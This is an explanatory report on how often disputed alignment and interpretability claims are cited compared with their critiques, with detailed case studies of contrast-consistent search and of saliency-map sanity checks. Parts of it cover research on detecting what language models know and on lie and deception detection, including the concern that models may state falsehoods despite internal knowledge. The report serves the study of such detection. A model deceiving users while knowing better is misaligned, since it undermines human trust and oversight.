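# How Often Alignment Research Claims Are Cited Compared With the Papers That Refute Them

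## What the citation gap is and how to measure it

AI alignment researchers study how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Researchers in the neighbouring field of interpretability study what goes on inside those systems. Both groups publish fast, mostly in conference papers and preprints (papers posted online before peer review), and sometimes dispute a prominent finding within months of its publication. The disputed paper often keeps collecting citations much faster than the paper that disputes it. The citation gap is the ratio between the two papers' citation counts.

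Here, the "original" is the paper that makes a positive claim, and the "critique" is the later work that challenges it. A large gap between their citation counts might mean that researchers are building on a mistake, but it might also mean very little. Citation counts measure only the size of the gap. Finding out whether later authors rely on the disputed claim requires reading the citing papers, and finding out whether the critique was right requires looking at the experiments. People who discuss these gaps tend to confuse these three things.

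### Why a disputed claim keeps collecting citations

In *Do "bad" citations have "good" effects?*, Bao and Teplitskiy (2023) distinguish substantive citing, the conventional acknowledgement of an intellectual debt, from rhetorical citing, where an author cites a paper because it helps persuade readers, whether or not it influenced the work. Rhetorical citing does not require close reading. In surveys that Bao and Teplitskiy review, authors report citing papers they had not read carefully, and in one sample of psychology citations 9.5% mischaracterised the cited paper outright. An author who has not read a paper carefully is unlikely to notice that someone has challenged its claim.

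Papers with many citations also attract more, because researchers can't read everything and use citation counts to choose what to read. A new critique is at a disadvantage because it starts with no citations. Critiques are also hard for readers to find. In *The incidence and role of negative citations in science*, Catalini, Lacetera and Oettl (2015) point out that a scientist would have to go through everything that cites a paper to learn whether later work has corrected it.

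Catalini and colleagues' own data come from immunology. They trained a classifier on 15,000 hand-labelled citations and ran it on 762,355 citations made in one journal between 1998 and 2007. About 2.4% were negative, meaning that the citing paper reported a disagreement, an inconsistency or a failure to replicate. The criticised papers were more prominent than the rest. Compared with papers of similar age and citation history, they lost only a few citations, and the loss appeared eight or more years after the first negative citation. A critical sentence is a much weaker signal than a whole paper written against a claim, so the result may not apply to full critiques. Still, it gives no reason to expect that criticism will quickly stop a paper from being cited.

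Machine learning has an institutional problem on top of this. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a proposal for a conference track devoted to refutations, point out that the large conferences have no editorial board with the power to remove a flawed paper or attach a correction, and that nothing can compel authors to withdraw one. They give the example of Doc2Vec, a 2014 method for turning documents into lists of numbers. The paper has nearly 14,000 citations, although its second author has stated publicly that the other author's results were not reproducible. A reader can learn this only by piecing together comments scattered across the internet. (Presumably many of the 14,000 come from people who simply used the method.)

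Authors can revise their own preprints. According to *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications*, an essay on how to check published safety work, this is probably not enough, because someone with 50 papers can hardly address every objection to them.

### What the critique leaves standing

A critique is a refutation only if it contradicts the original paper's claim. One case collected by Schaeffer and colleagues concerns a paper that won an award at ICML 2022, a leading machine learning conference. The paper claimed that training on a condensed version of a dataset yields models that perform well and protect privacy. Carlini and colleagues replied that statistical tests showed no gain in privacy over a naive baseline, and that the proof relied on an assumption stronger than its result. If they are right, their reply refutes the privacy claim.

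Other critiques narrow the claim. Researchers predicted in several papers, one of them in *Nature*, that generative models would degrade quickly as developers train them on the output of earlier models. Gerstgrasser and others answered that, in the experiments behind this prediction, these researchers had trained each new model only on the output of the one before it. With a more realistic mixture of real and synthetic data, Gerstgrasser and others found little or no degradation. The original result still holds under its own assumption, but it no longer supports the forecast about future AI models.

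A critique may also report that somebody tried a method on a practical task and got no benefit, or less than from a simpler tool. Several critiques of sparse autoencoders are of this sort. A sparse autoencoder is a tool for splitting a network's activations (the numbers it computes internally while processing an input) into parts that people can read. Such a report can be correct without contradicting the original paper, because the authors may never have promised that the method would do that particular task.

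These differences determine what counts as a mistaken citation. It is correct to cite the model-degradation papers for what happens under purely synthetic training, but citing them as proof that future models will collapse relies on the contested claim. Anyone counting mistaken citations therefore has to write down the contested claim first, and two people who define it differently will get different counts.

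### The three measures

Start the clock on the day the critique appeared. From then on, let *O* be the number of papers that cite the original, *C* the number that cite the critique and *B* the number that cite both. Let *U* be the number of papers among the *O* that rely on the contested claim without telling the reader that anyone contests it. These are the uncritical citations. Then:

$$\text{citation gap} = \frac{O}{C}$$

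$$\text{co-citation share} = \frac{B}{O}$$

$$\text{share of uncritical citations} = \frac{U}{O}$$

All four letters stand for numbers of papers, so a paper that mentions the original six times counts once.

Suppose that after a critique appears, the original paper gains 400 citations and the critique 80, and 60 papers cite both. The citation gap is 400/80 = 5, and the co-citation share is 60/400 = 15%. The other 340 papers cite only the original. Someone reads them and finds that 90 rely on the contested claim and 250 cite the original for something else, such as its code or problem statement. The share of uncritical citations is 90/400 = 22.5%.

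The gap limits the co-citation share. The papers that cite both cannot outnumber the papers that cite the critique, so the share cannot exceed one divided by the gap. In the example the ceiling is 20%, and the actual share of 15% is fairly close to it. With a gap of 50 the ceiling would be 2%, however conscientious researchers were about citing critiques. A tiny co-citation share therefore adds little information when the gap is already known to be huge.

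The share of uncritical citations can vary while the gap stays at 5 and the co-citation share stays at 15%. The uncritical share would be 2.5% if only 10 of the 340 papers relied on the claim, and 75% if 300 did.

Co-citation is also an indirect sign of awareness. An author may cite both the original and the critique but still treat the claim as settled; the invented example assumes that none of the 60 did this. An author may also know about the critique but leave it out because they find it unconvincing. *The origin, consequence, and visibility of criticism in science* (2024), a large study of critical letters to journals, uses co-citation in the same way and acknowledges that it cannot confirm the assumption behind it.

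The share of uncritical citations comes closest to what people worry about, but it takes the most work to measure because someone has to read the citing sentences. Reading a random sample of 100 of the 400 papers would give an estimate within about eight percentage points of the true 22.5%, which is accurate enough for most purposes.

Existing citation labels are of limited help in measuring the gap. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) applies a common scheme to citations written by language models. The scheme separates supporting citations, which endorse the cited work; contrasting citations, which dispute it or set the new work against it; and mentioning citations, which refer to it neutrally. But a neutral mention in an introduction can repeat a contested claim as established fact, and a supporting citation may endorse a part of the paper that nobody disputes.

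### Why a large gap can be innocent

The original paper has had longer to collect citations than its critique, and Thelwall (2025), in *Is OpenAlex suitable for research quality evaluation*, gives the standard warning that raw counts for articles of different ages are not comparable. Counting citations to both papers from the day the critique was published removes that head start. The original still benefits from the reputation it has built up by then, and from citations in papers that were nearly finished when the critique came out and whose authors could not have known of it. A careful count would leave out the first few months after the critique's publication, or at least report them separately.

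The original paper also usually covers more than the critique. It may pose a problem, introduce a method, release code and report a dozen results, while the critique deals with one of them. People who use the code cite the original without taking a position on the contested claim, and these method-use citations can make up most of the total for a popular tool.

The field has also grown. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three main machine learning conferences, accepted 55,794 papers between 2019 and the summer of 2026. A language model classified 2,328 of them, or 4.2%, as AI safety papers from their titles and abstracts. There were 9 in 2019, 101 in 2023, 370 in 2024, 744 in 2025 and, even without NeurIPS, 999 in 2026. Interpretability was the largest topic, with 657 papers over the whole period. The count omits preprints, workshop papers and blog posts, where much safety work appears, so it understates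 the size of the field, but the upward trend is probably correct.

About nine in ten of these safety papers date from 2024 or later, so citations to any original or critique published before then should rise steeply whatever its merits. An original whose yearly citations doubled between 2024 and 2025 only kept pace with the field. This growth inflates the counts for both originals and critiques, so it need not change the ratio between them. It mainly misleads people who look at raw totals, or who compare an original's citations before and after the critique and conclude that the critique was ignored.

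Fast-moving fields, however, tend to cite recent work, which should favour the critique because it is the newer paper. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) finds that in papers on reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, 62.2% of citations go to work less than two years old. The figure is 46.8% in papers on older-style evaluation metrics. A gap that stays wide for years in a field like that is harder to explain by habit alone, although a popular tool could still produce one.

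### Google Scholar, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex

The size of the gap also depends on which database counts the citations. Google Scholar crawls the web and covers the most sources. According to its *Publisher Support* page, it includes theses, preprints and technical reports as well as peer-reviewed papers, and it groups the versions of a work together and combines their citations. Martin-Martin and colleagues found in 2019 that 48% to 65% of the citations that only Google Scholar picks up come from outside journals. Mazure quotes this result in *Why are my citations lower in Elements than in Google Scholar?* to explain the service's higher counts to library users.

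Google Scholar's broad coverage makes its citation counts less reliable. *Google Scholar is manipulatable* (2024) describes uploading 20 ChatGPT-generated articles to three preprint servers, after which Google Scholar credited a nonexistent scientist with the citations in them. Google Scholar kept counting citations from one server even after the articles had disappeared from that server, although its help pages say the index generally reflects the current state of the web.

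Semantic Scholar, which the Allen Institute for AI runs, draws on more than 50 sources, including publishers, preprint servers and its own web crawler. *The Semantic Scholar Open Data Platform* (Kinney, Anastasiades and colleagues, 2023) describes how it processes papers. Software extracts the bibliography from each paper's PDF, a trained model merges duplicate records, and a matching program links each bibliography entry to a paper in the database. The system also stores the sentence around each citation and labels the citation as background, use of methods or comparison of results. This makes uncritical citations easier to measure, because a reader can set aside most method-use citations and go straight to the relevant sentences.

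OpenAlex is a non-profit database that draws much of its data from Crossref, a registry to which publishers submit information about their papers. Borrego and Urbano (2025) found in *OpenAlex* that 64% of the database's 271 million records listed no references. Some of those records are library guides and similar material, but ordinary papers lose references too, because OpenAlex drops any that point to works outside the database. It also tends to keep the preprint, conference and journal versions of a work as separate records, each with its own citation count.

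Citation counts for the same paper can differ widely between databases. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, found 206,819 citations on Google Scholar and 6,466 on OpenAlex for "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the design behind today's language models. The first count is about 32 times the second, so a citation gap that takes its top number from Google Scholar and its bottom number from OpenAlex can be large even when the two papers are cited equally often.

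Both counts must therefore come from the same database. They must also be collected on the same day, because citation counts keep growing, and a recent critique's count can grow by a large fraction within months.

Even then, some distortion remains. Li and colleagues argue that split records do little harm to relative comparisons if all the data come from the same source. That is plausible for averages over the 106,622 papers they studied, but less so for a single pair, where the original may exist in three versions and the critique in one. Databases with similar totals can also differ on individual articles. Haupka (2025), in *Is Semantic Scholar suitable for enriching references in OpenAlex?*, found that across some 37.5 million journal articles, OpenAlex held about 983 million linked references and Semantic Scholar 897 million, yet Semantic Scholar had more for about 9 million of the articles.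 That study covered journal articles, whereas alignment papers are mostly preprints and conference papers. It is sensible to calculate the gap separately in two databases and check whether the results roughly agree.

None of this helps when citations to the critique can't be counted. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) lists critiques, replications and minor negative results among the useful information that often never gets into a paper, and databases may omit blog posts altogether. The ratio's denominator, the number of citations to the critique, is then close to zero regardless of who read it.

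### No survey of alignment papers yet

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have measured the citation gap over a sample of alignment papers. The closest work is Navaie (2026), *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*. In a pilot, Navaie checked whether each of ten alignment papers cites an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. None did. The pilot had only one reader, and with ten papers the true rate could be as high as 28%. A full sample of at least 30 papers is still in progress. A low rate is not very surprising, because a paper that introduces a claim can seldom cite a replication of it. The pilot also measures only whether papers cite checks on their own claims, not what happens to a claim's citations after someone challenges it.

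Other work on the field addresses different questions. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) analyses 6,442 conference papers to show how little the safety and ethics communities mix. *Rerunning AI safety papers on every frontier release* describes how Second Look Research, which ran a replication fellowship in the summer of 2026, repeats safety experiments, often on newer models. These replications can help show whether the original findings hold, but they don't examine how often those findings are cited.

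The evidence on alignment research is therefore a set of cases. They can show that a wide gap exists and what the citing authors were doing, but not how common wide gaps are. They probably overrepresent famous original papers, since those are the ones that attract critics.

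## Contrast-consistent search: a method for finding what a language model knows

A language model can write something false even when its activations contain the information needed for the right answer. Developers train models to imitate human text, including its mistakes, or to produce answers that human raters like, and raters miss errors. Training on answers that people have checked would help only with questions that people can check. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) therefore tried to read correct answers from the activations without labelled examples, using a method they named contrast-consistent search (CCS). In December 2023, a team made up mostly of Google DeepMind researchers published a critique of the paper's central claim.

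### How the method works

CCS relies on a logical property of truth. A clear yes-or-no question can't have both answers, so the probabilities of yes and no should add up to one. Burns and colleagues expected few other features inside a language model to have this property.

The researcher first turns each question into a contrast pair, two texts that differ only in the answer. "Are cats mammals?" becomes "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The model processes both texts, and the researcher records its activations at the end of each. One text is true and the other false, but a more obvious difference is that one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove that difference, the researcher normalises the recordings by subtracting the average "Yes" recording from each "Yes" recording and the average "No" recording from each "No" recording.

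A probe then converts each recording into a probability that the text is true. A probe is a very small classifier, here just a weighted sum of the activations squeezed into the range from 0 to 1. Let $p^+$ be its output for the "Yes" text and $p^-$ its output for the "No" text. Training adjusts the weights to make this loss as small as possible, averaged over all the pairs:

$$L = \left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min\{p^+, p^-\}^2$$

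The first term, the consistency term, is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would meet this condition but be useless. Burns and colleagues therefore added the confidence term, which is small only if at least one of the probabilities is close to zero.

Suppose the probe outputs 0.9 for "Yes" and 0.2 for "No". The consistency term is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01, the confidence term is 0.2² = 0.04, and the loss is 0.05. For its final answer the method averages $p^+$ and $1 - p^-$, which gives 0.85, so the answer is yes. Other outputs give other losses:

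| $p^+$ | $p^-$ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

The first two rows have the same loss although they give opposite answers, so the loss cannot distinguish a probe that is always right from one that is always wrong. In their evaluations, Burns and colleagues scored both readings of each probe against the correct answers and kept the better one, so no probe could score below 50%. This matters for some of the later criticism. In an appendix, they describe how one could in principle choose between the readings without labels.

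### What the original paper found

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six language models and ten datasets, with tasks such as judging whether a review is positive, identifying a text's topic and answering questions about a passage. They compared it with zero-shot answering, in which the researcher asks the model directly and takes the answer to which it assigns a higher probability. Shifting the threshold so that the answers split evenly raised zero-shot accuracy from 62.8% to 67.2%. CCS reached 71.2%, and a probe trained on the correct answers reached 83.7%.

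The paper's abstract describes the gain as an average over six models, but the average covers five. Burns and colleagues reasonably left out T0, because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets, including some of the test questions. T0's direct answers scored 90.5%, compared with 77.6% for CCS, and including it would have reduced the average gain to 1.2 points. Among the other five models, CCS was 12.7 points ahead on T5, 2.2 points behind on RoBERTa, and 1.7 to 5.7 points ahead on the remaining three.

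A second experiment came closer to the paper's purpose. Burns and colleagues put a series of wrongly answered questions before each real question, hoping to mislead the model's output without changing what it represents internally. This hardly affected most of the models, but on UnifiedQA, zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The result is suggestive, but it comes from only one model. According to a footnote in the paper, correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the long prefix may simply have confused the model.

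The probes also transferred between tasks. A probe trained only on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% across the datasets, slightly better than probes trained on each dataset separately. A probe that had picked up only some quirk of the reviews probably could not do this.

The paper makes two claims. The critics mostly accept the first, that a researcher can get fairly accurate answers out of activations without labels. They dispute the second, that CCS works because truth has a consistency structure that few other features share, so a probe with a low loss has probably found what the model knows. Burns and colleagues were careful about this second claim in places, writing that in practice CCS just finds a direction in the activations that gives high accuracy, and asking in what sense it was finding truth. They also had not tested it on a model that was actively lying.

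### Doubts in the first year

In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (March 2023), Roger reran the experiments on two of the models, using only datasets that a probe trained with labels could solve. He thought the research direction was promising but felt that people "often got a bit carried away" with the results.

His most striking finding was that probes with random weights and no training averaged 75% accuracy on some of the easy datasets. The rule of keeping the better reading partly explains this, since a random probe that is right 25% of the time counts as 75% accurate. Trained CCS probes still did better, but 50% was clearly the wrong baseline.

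Roger also trained a probe, forced the next one to use a direction at right angles to the first, and repeated this 20 times. Accuracy declined only slightly. He argued that if 20 different directions all seem to track truth, it may be hard to pick out the one that represents the model's beliefs. He also found that the loss on new questions was sometimes above 0.20, the loss a probe would get by always answering 0.4. Such probes often rated "Yes" and "No" both true or both false but still got the right answer after averaging, so consistency can hardly explain their accuracy.

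Burns replied in the comments that he agreed with most of the findings but not with the interpretation. He considered going from 75% to 95% accuracy a large improvement, since it removes four fifths of the errors. He had never claimed that CCS finds a unique direction, and he suspected that the 20 probes were sorting statements into much the same two groups. He regarded CCS as a clustering method and cared much more about whether the clusters were accurate than about the loss. He also doubted that current models have beliefs in any deep sense.

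This is a reasonable defence of CCS as a tool that works in practice. It gives less support to the contested claim, because high accuracy on questions people can already answer doesn't show what the probe would detect on questions they can't.

Others raised related problems in 2023. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann found that CCS sometimes learns features unrelated to truth, and argued that consistency alone cannot guarantee that a probe has identified truth. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* points out that the original experiments all used datasets in which each answer was correct equally often. Balancing a dataset this way requires knowing the answers, and the post shows that CCS can fail on imbalanced data.

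### The proof that any feature will do

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, went after the loss itself. Their first theorem is short enough to give in full. Take any yes-or-no property of a question, for instance whether it contains an even number of letters. Let $h$ be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't. Now define a probe by $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1 - h$. The two terms of the loss are

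$$\left[h - (1 - (1 - h))\right]^2 = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \min\{h,\, 1-h\}^2 = 0$$

The second term is zero because one of $h$ and $1-h$ is always zero. The probe therefore has a perfect loss, and its averaged answer is exactly $h$. So a probe that outputs whether the number of letters is even does as well on the loss as a probe that tracks the truth.

A real probe never outputs exactly 0 or 1, so the second theorem covers imperfect probes. You can make any probe give any set of answers by keeping its two outputs where they already give the desired answer and subtracting each from 1 where they don't. For example, the pair (0.9, 0.2), which meant yes, becomes (0.1, 0.8), which means no.

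The consistency term is 0.01 both before and after this change. The original confidence term falls from 0.04 to 0.01, because it rewards outputs near 0 but not outputs near 1. Farquhar and colleagues treated this as a flaw and used a symmetric version, the square of the smallest of $p^+$, $p^-$, $1-p^+$ and $1-p^-$, which is 0.01 in both cases. With this correction, for any probe and any chosen set of answers, there is another probe that gives those answers and has the same loss.

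The theorems show that such probes exist, not that CCS fails. As Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, a weighted sum of activations may be unable to express most of these probes, and training may never find them. But the theorems do remove the reason for expecting CCS to succeed, since the consistency requirement doesn't guarantee that it finds truth. If CCS does find truth, it is because truth happens to be prominent in the activations, or because of some detail of the prompt or the training procedure. Only experiments can show whether the probes find truth.

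### Banana, Shed and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues ran these experiments on three language models, mainly the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. They trained 50 CCS probes per setting from different random starting points. They also tried two standard methods that don't use consistency: principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the data vary most, and k-means, which sorts the data into clusters.

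The first experiment tested whether the methods could tell positive film reviews from negative ones. With ordinary prompts they did well, as in the original paper. Farquhar and colleagues then added a random word, "Banana" or "Shed", to the end of each contrast pair, and accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance. PCA and k-means separated Banana from Shed instead. The CCS probes split into groups, and a substantial number of the probes identified the added word with 100% accuracy.

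Both texts in a pair end in the same word, so a CCS probe that simply detected "Banana" would output nearly 1 for both texts in a "Banana" pair, and the loss would be close to 2, the worst possible. To avoid this, the probe constructed in the first theorem has to output a high number for texts that say "positive" and end in "Banana", and for texts that say "negative" and end in "Shed". Averaging then recovers the added word. Normalisation doesn't prevent this, because it removes the average difference between "positive" and "negative" texts but not the combination of label and word.

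Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that text in real datasets doesn't end in "Banana" or "Shed". They also tested a more natural prompt, which introduced Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and stated her randomly chosen opinion of each review. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. One mention of her opinion was enough for Chinchilla and T5, but with a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, Farquhar and colleagues had to repeat it several times to get a clear effect. The probes may not represent Alice's beliefs, though, because they might only detect whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" matches the proposed answer.

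In the third experiment, the prompt contains no opinion on the text in question. Alice sorts texts by topic, and worked examples in the prompt explain that she is an anti-capitalist who gives the wrong answer whenever the topic is a company. On company texts, almost half of the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would give. The probes did well on all the other topics, so they hadn't failed in general. But PCA and k-means mostly kept giving the correct answer here, and the instruction-trained T5 was accurate with either prompt.

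Farquhar and colleagues also varied the wording of prompts in ordinary ways. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Chinchilla's results improved when the prompt included an instruction to interpret questions literally. The effect was less systematic in the other models. A method that detected the model's knowledge shouldn't depend much on such instructions, and without the correct answers nobody could tell which prompt gave more accurate results.

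CCS and PCA gave the same answers more often than two independent methods of equal accuracy would. The original paper had already reported similar accuracy for the two, 70.1% for PCA and 71.2% for CCS. Most of CCS's accuracy seems to come from the contrast pairs, and rather little from the consistency loss.

This refutes the contested claim by the standard of the previous section, because consistency does not single out knowledge, either in theory or in these experiments. The accuracy figures still hold. So does the evidence that activations contain information about truth, since probes trained with labels worked throughout.

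Burns suggested in 2022 that a model would represent only a few truth-like features, so researchers could list the candidates and work out which one is the model's own view. Farquhar and colleagues think there will be many, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people, and each set of beliefs is roughly consistent. They conjecture that the problem will also affect future methods that use stricter consistency conditions, but their experiments cover only methods that existed in 2023.

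### Unsupervised elicitation after the critique

Research on getting answers from models without labels continued, and is now usually called unsupervised elicitation. One newer method, internal coherence maximization, searches for a set of true-or-false labels that are logically consistent and that the model can easily predict from one another, without using a probe. When the training set is small, training a model on these labels can work as well as training it on the correct ones.

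In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether such methods have the weakness that Farquhar and colleagues found in CCS. The work came from Anthropic and two research fellowships, and Roger is a co-author. The team compared CCS and PCA with a method related to internal coherence maximization, which uses less compute and repeatedly feeds a model's own answers back to it as examples. They also trained probes on an easy task with known answers, hoping the probes would work on a harder task.

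Their first test modified solutions to school mathematics problems. Adding a character who agrees with one of two solutions, chosen at random, lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than ten percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered it by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two. This fits the idea that the methods pick up whatever is most prominent to the language model, and that an opinion is more prominent than punctuation.

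Another test, with no planted feature, used political statements that fact-checkers had rated, and the prompt asked whether each statement was factually correct. Nearly every method gave answers that matched the speaker's political leaning better than the facts. The exception was a combination of many PCA probes, which did worse on a similar test with online comments. The complaint that "Banana" and "Shed" are artificial does not apply to these results, because political slant occurs in real data.

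Results on unbalanced data were more mixed. When all the mathematics solutions in the training set were wrong, CCS and PCA did about as well as with a balanced set, or better, which surprised Canavan and colleagues. When all the solutions were right, both did much worse. On a more realistic task, spotting malicious computer commands after training on data in which at least 99% of commands were safe, no unsupervised method scored above 0.75, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probe trained on an easy task reached 0.87 with a large model but only 0.67 with a smaller one.

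Canavan and colleagues also mixed mathematics with political value judgements, which have no correct answer. The methods were often about as confident on the politics as on the mathematics. According to *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), the blog version of the study, the method that feeds answers back ended up marking every politically liberal answer as correct.

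No technique reliably handled all three difficulties, and combining techniques only partly helped. The study leaves out methods that retrain the whole model, but the central finding of the 2023 critique has held up on newer models and less artificial data.

### Who cites the critique

One aggregator has listed 262 citations for the original and 20 for the critique, about 13 to 1. These counts are rough, and they are not strictly comparable since the aggregator stored them at different times. The citation gap is probably wide, but the ratio does not measure it, because the 262 also include citations from the year before the critique existed, which the gap as defined earlier leaves out.

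Eight papers from July 2024 to September 2026 that cite the original give some idea of how researchers use it. The sample is small and not random, and several of them are directly about CCS or lie detection.

Canavan and colleagues cite both papers and build on the critique. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) was also written in response to the problem. It introduces CCS by repeating the contested claim that the method extracts a model's latent knowledge. It then cites 2023 work, almost certainly the critique, for the point that the most prominent feature left after normalisation need not be knowledge, and proposes a different normalisation to fix this. A reader who judged the paper by the first statement alone would wrongly count it as an uncritical citation.

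*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) reports from its own experiments that CCS does not reliably find a good probe on every dataset. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that developed a follow-up method, also reports that results vary greatly between runs, datasets and models. Researchers can evidently discover some of CCS's problems by running it, without reading any critique.

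The clearest uncritical statement is in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025), which describes CCS as a method that "enables unsupervised extraction of latent factual beliefs" and then builds new measures on it. The passage does not indicate that anyone disputes this description.

Two other papers are harder to classify. *A Little Confidence Goes a Long Way* (2024) starts from CCS to build a new classifier but replaces the consistency term. This is mostly a method-use citation, and the paper can hardly be relying on a term it replaces. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes CCS in two sentences as a probe for an axis that separates positive from negative propositions. It criticizes even CCS for needing carefully built datasets, but in that passage it doesn't mention the dispute over what the axis represents.

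The last two papers, *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) and *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), are about detecting lies and deception. Both list the original in their references, but that alone doesn't show whether they rely on the contested claim.

At least one of the eight papers cites the critique, and a second almost certainly does. One clearly relies on the contested claim when it introduces CCS. These are minimum figures, because a paper that describes CCS without qualification in one place may discuss the critique in another. If the CCS paper really had 13 times as many citations as the critique, no more than about 8% of the papers citing it could also cite the critique, so two out of eight is a high proportion. This may be luck, or people who work closely on CCS may know its critics.

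*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* also shows how a co-citation share can underestimate awareness of objections to CCS. It cites Levinstein and Herrmann's paper, so its authors knew of a serious objection whether or not they also cite Farquhar and colleagues. Several other early objections, including Roger's, appeared as forum posts, which databases may miss.

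## Saliency maps: a famous critique and the methods it tested

A saliency map is an image that shows which parts of a picture mattered most to a neural network's decision. When a network labels a photograph "dog", the map might be bright over the dog's head and dark over the lawn. Researchers use these maps to explain decisions and to find faults, such as a network relying on the lawn to recognise dogs. There is normally no known correct map to compare against, so researchers long judged the methods largely by whether the maps looked right.

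*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) found that some popular methods produce much the same map whether or not the network has learned anything. Unlike the critique of CCS, this paper became famous, but it still has only about a ninth as many citations as Grad-CAM, one of the methods it tested. Grad-CAM passed the tests, so this is not a case of a refuted paper being cited more than its refutation.

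### How the main methods work

An image classifier gives each class a score. Let $S(x)$ be the score for the class of interest, where $x$ is the image as a list of pixel values. The simplest saliency map is the gradient:

$$E_{\text{grad}}(x) = \frac{\partial S}{\partial x}$$

For each pixel, this measures how much the score would change if the pixel became slightly brighter. The resulting maps tend to be noisy.

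*Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced a variation called guided backpropagation. A computer finds the gradient by working backwards through the network from the score to the pixels. Many image networks contain ReLUs, units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Guided backpropagation also replaces negative gradients with zero at every ReLU on the way back. The maps are cleaner and more attractive, but *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) points out that there is no clear sense in which they are better.

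Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2017), in *Grad-CAM*, doesn't go all the way back to the pixels. It stops at the last convolutional layer, where each of many filters records on a coarse grid how strongly it detects its pattern in each part of the image. If $A^k$ is the grid for filter $k$ and $Z$ is the number of cells in it, the method first calculates how much the filter matters to the class, and then adds up the weighted grids:

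$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{ij}} \qquad\qquad E_{\text{Grad-CAM}} = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

Suppose the class "dog" gives a fur filter a weight of 0.5 and a grass filter a weight of −0.2. A cell where these filters output 4 and 1 gets 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8 and appears bright. A cell where they output 0 and 5 gets −1, which the ReLU changes to 0. The map is a blurry patch because the grid is coarse. For finer detail, Selvaraju and colleagues multiplied this map, pixel by pixel, by the guided backpropagation map, a combination called Guided Grad-CAM.

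Integrated gradients starts from a baseline image $b$, usually a black one, and fades in the real image as a number $r$ rises from 0 to 1. It averages the gradient along the way and multiplies the average by the difference between the two images:

$$E_{\text{IG}}(x) = (x - b)\int_0^1 E_{\text{grad}}\big(b + r\,(x - b)\big)\,dr$$

### Random weights and random labels

Adebayo and colleagues reasoned that a map can explain a network only if it depends on what the network has learned. In their first sanity check, they replaced the weights of Inception v3, a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs, with random numbers. They did this in 17 steps, starting at the output and working back towards the image, and compared the map with the original as they went. A method fails the check if its maps stay similar to the original.

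For the second check, the team shuffled the training labels of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing images, and trained networks on the shuffled data. These networks could only memorise the labels, and they reached over 95% accuracy on the training images but did no better than chance on new ones. A map that reflects the relationship between images and labels should look different for such a network than for one trained on the true labels.

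Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps changed little when the team randomised the layers near the output. A viewer would see a crisp outline of the object in such a map and might well take it as evidence that the network had recognised the object.

Adebayo and colleagues compared the failing methods to edge detectors, classical programs that trace outlines in an image without using any trained model. They showed how this can happen with a tiny network that has one 3 × 3 filter, a ReLU at each position and a sum at the end. Each pixel affects nine ReLUs, the one at its own position and the eight around it. Let $a_n$ be 1 if the $n$th of these is active and 0 if it isn't, and let $w_n$ be the filter weight that connects the pixel to it. The gradient at the pixel is then

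$$a_1 w_1 + a_2 w_2 + \dots + a_9 w_9$$

For a given filter, the map's value at each pixel depends only on which of the nine ReLUs are active. In a uniform area such as a clear sky, the same ones are active everywhere, so the map is flat. The pattern changes at the edge of an object, so the edge shows up in the map even if the weights are random.

Integrated gradients has a different problem, because it multiplies the gradients by the image. The background pixels of an MNIST digit are zero, so with a black baseline the map is zero there for any network, and the digit's shape remains visible. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, confirmed that this multiplication puts the input's structure into the map regardless of the network's parameters. They also found that conclusions about images don't transfer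 directly to text.

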